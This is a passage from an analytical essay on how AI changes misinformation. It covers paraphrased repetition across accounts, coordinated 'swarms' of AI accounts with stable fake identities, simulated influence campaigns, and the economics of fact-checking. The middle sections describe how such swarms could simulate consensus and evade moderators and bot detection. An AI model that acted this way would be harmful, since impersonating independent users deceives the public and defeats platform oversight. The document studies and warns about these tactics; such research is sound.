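The benefit may be smaller in practice than the study suggests. The researchers tested their method on posts with unusually low predicted spread, which had the most room for improvement, and the rewriting system had learned to score well on that same prediction. Asking a language model to improve the text without telling it about the audience raised predicted spread by 14 per cent, so tailoring added only about seven percentage points. Participants also had to read two versions of a post and choose between them, whereas Simon, Altay and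 Mercier argue that most people would scroll past both.

AI could also make repetition more effective. People are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines how campaigns could use AI to reword a message across many accounts. Campaigns have long posted identical text, but moderators can easily find the copies, and readers may notice that one author wrote them. Reworded versions could look like the opinions of many separate people.

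### Accounts that imitate an audience

Schroeder and colleagues take this idea further in a 2026 *Science* article. They describe a "swarm" of AI accounts that keep stable identities, remember earlier conversations and pursue a common goal, while each writes in a different way. Such a swarm needs little human supervision and adapts to people's responses. Pennycook and Rand, whose experiments tested accuracy prompts, are among the article's 22 authors.

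They argue that people judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it. If hundreds of apparently independent users repeat a false story, readers may infer that many people believe it and share it themselves. A swarm of AI accounts could then create some of the demand that Simon, Altay and Mercier treat as a limit. Likes and replies from these accounts could also push a story up a feed that ranks posts by engagement.

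Schroeder and colleagues distinguish these projections from what researchers have already documented, and they mention possible opposing effects. People who suspect that many accounts are fake may pay more attention to established news outlets or move to private groups. They may also rely more on celebrities and politicians, some of whom spread falsehoods themselves.

Swarms would also make studies like the one by Vosoughi and colleagues harder to do. Those researchers used a program to remove suspected bots, but accounts that write varied, natural text would be harder to detect. A large cascade could then consist partly of AI accounts reposting one another.

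In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated such a campaign on an artificial social network. Language models played 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 campaign accounts. The researchers ran each of two scenarios 13 times with the campaign and 13 times without it.

About half of the ordinary users came into contact with a campaign account. By one measure, ordinary users passed on little of the campaign's material, but another measure suggests that the material also reached most users through other ordinary users. It is therefore unclear from the simulation how much such a campaign depends on people reposting its stories. Views moved in the campaign's intended direction, by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale for trust in Russia and 0.34 points for distrust of public institutions.

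Olejnik and colleagues warn that these figures do not estimate persuasion in the real world. They wrote a rule that shifted a simulated user's views after the user saw a relevant and convincing message, so the simulation could not test whether real people would respond that way. The campaign also had one account for every ten ordinary users. On a platform with 300 million users, the same ratio would require 30 million accounts.

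Simulated users may also be poor stand-ins for people who share false news. Those in *MOSAIC* shared more true news than false, partly because nine in ten posts were true, but they also shared true posts at a higher rate. Without fact-checking, users played by the language model GPT-4o made about 19 shares per 100 true posts and 4 per 100 false ones, though the rate for false posts is based on only two shares.

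The paper suggests that the models may be this cautious because they avoid sharing claims they are unsure about and because their developers trained them to be helpful and harmless. Neither tendency would offer much protection against a swarm whose operator had told it which stories to spread. The result is more useful as a warning to researchers that a simulation with unusually careful users could underestimate how far people would spread a false story.

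### The cost of being right

AI has also made corrections easier to produce, and it now writes about half of the Community Notes that X shows. But an invented story needs no evidence, while a correction usually requires someone to find a document, trace a photograph or ask a witness.

Suppose a false story and a correction each cost $20 to write, and gathering evidence for the correction costs another $80. Suppose AI then cuts the writing cost to two cents and the evidence cost to $8.

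| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| False story | $20 | $0.02 |
| Correction | $100 | $8.02 |
| Corrections for the price of 1,000 false stories | 200 | about 2.5 |

In this example, a correction now costs less than a twelfth of what it once did, but the fabricator's cost advantage has grown from 5:1 to about 400:1.

That ratio would matter less if fact-checkers could ignore the false stories that nobody reads. If only five of 1,000 stories spread, correcting those five would cost about $40, or twice what the fabricator spent. But it is hard to predict which five will spread. In the 2023 data on Community Notes, three quarters of reposts came before the note appeared, so waiting for a story to become popular loses much of the benefit of a correction. If fact-checkers had to investigate 100 stories to catch the five early enough, they would spend about $800, or 40 times as much as the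 fabricator.

*MOSAIC* also tested automated fact-checkers. One that relied on what its language model had learned in training caught 64 per cent of false posts, while one that could search the web caught all of them. In both cases, only about 22 per cent of the posts flagged as false really were, so each checker wrongly flagged more than three true posts for every false one it caught. The best version reviewed more posts at a time, which raised that share to 51 per cent, and it caught 90 per cent of the false posts.

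An automated fact-checker with that error rate would still need people to review its verdicts. DC Weekly's operators could publish articles with the model's notes still in them and carry on, but a fact-checker that often called true stories false would soon lose readers' trust. Automation therefore saves fabricators more review time than it saves fact-checkers.

Schroeder and colleagues give a related reason why helpful AI accounts can't simply cancel out malicious ones. People who want to inform the public should not impersonate others or invent supporters, so they can't use the tactics that might make a swarm effective. Outrage and fear also tend to attract more attention than careful explanation, although the Facebook parodies showed that a correction can spread widely if it is entertaining.

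Text that costs little to produce can even make evidence harder to find. An automated fact-checker that searches the web depends on what others have published. On the neglected subjects that GDI studied, much of that material came from the propagandists. Correcting a false story about such a subject may require original reporting that no news outlet has done.
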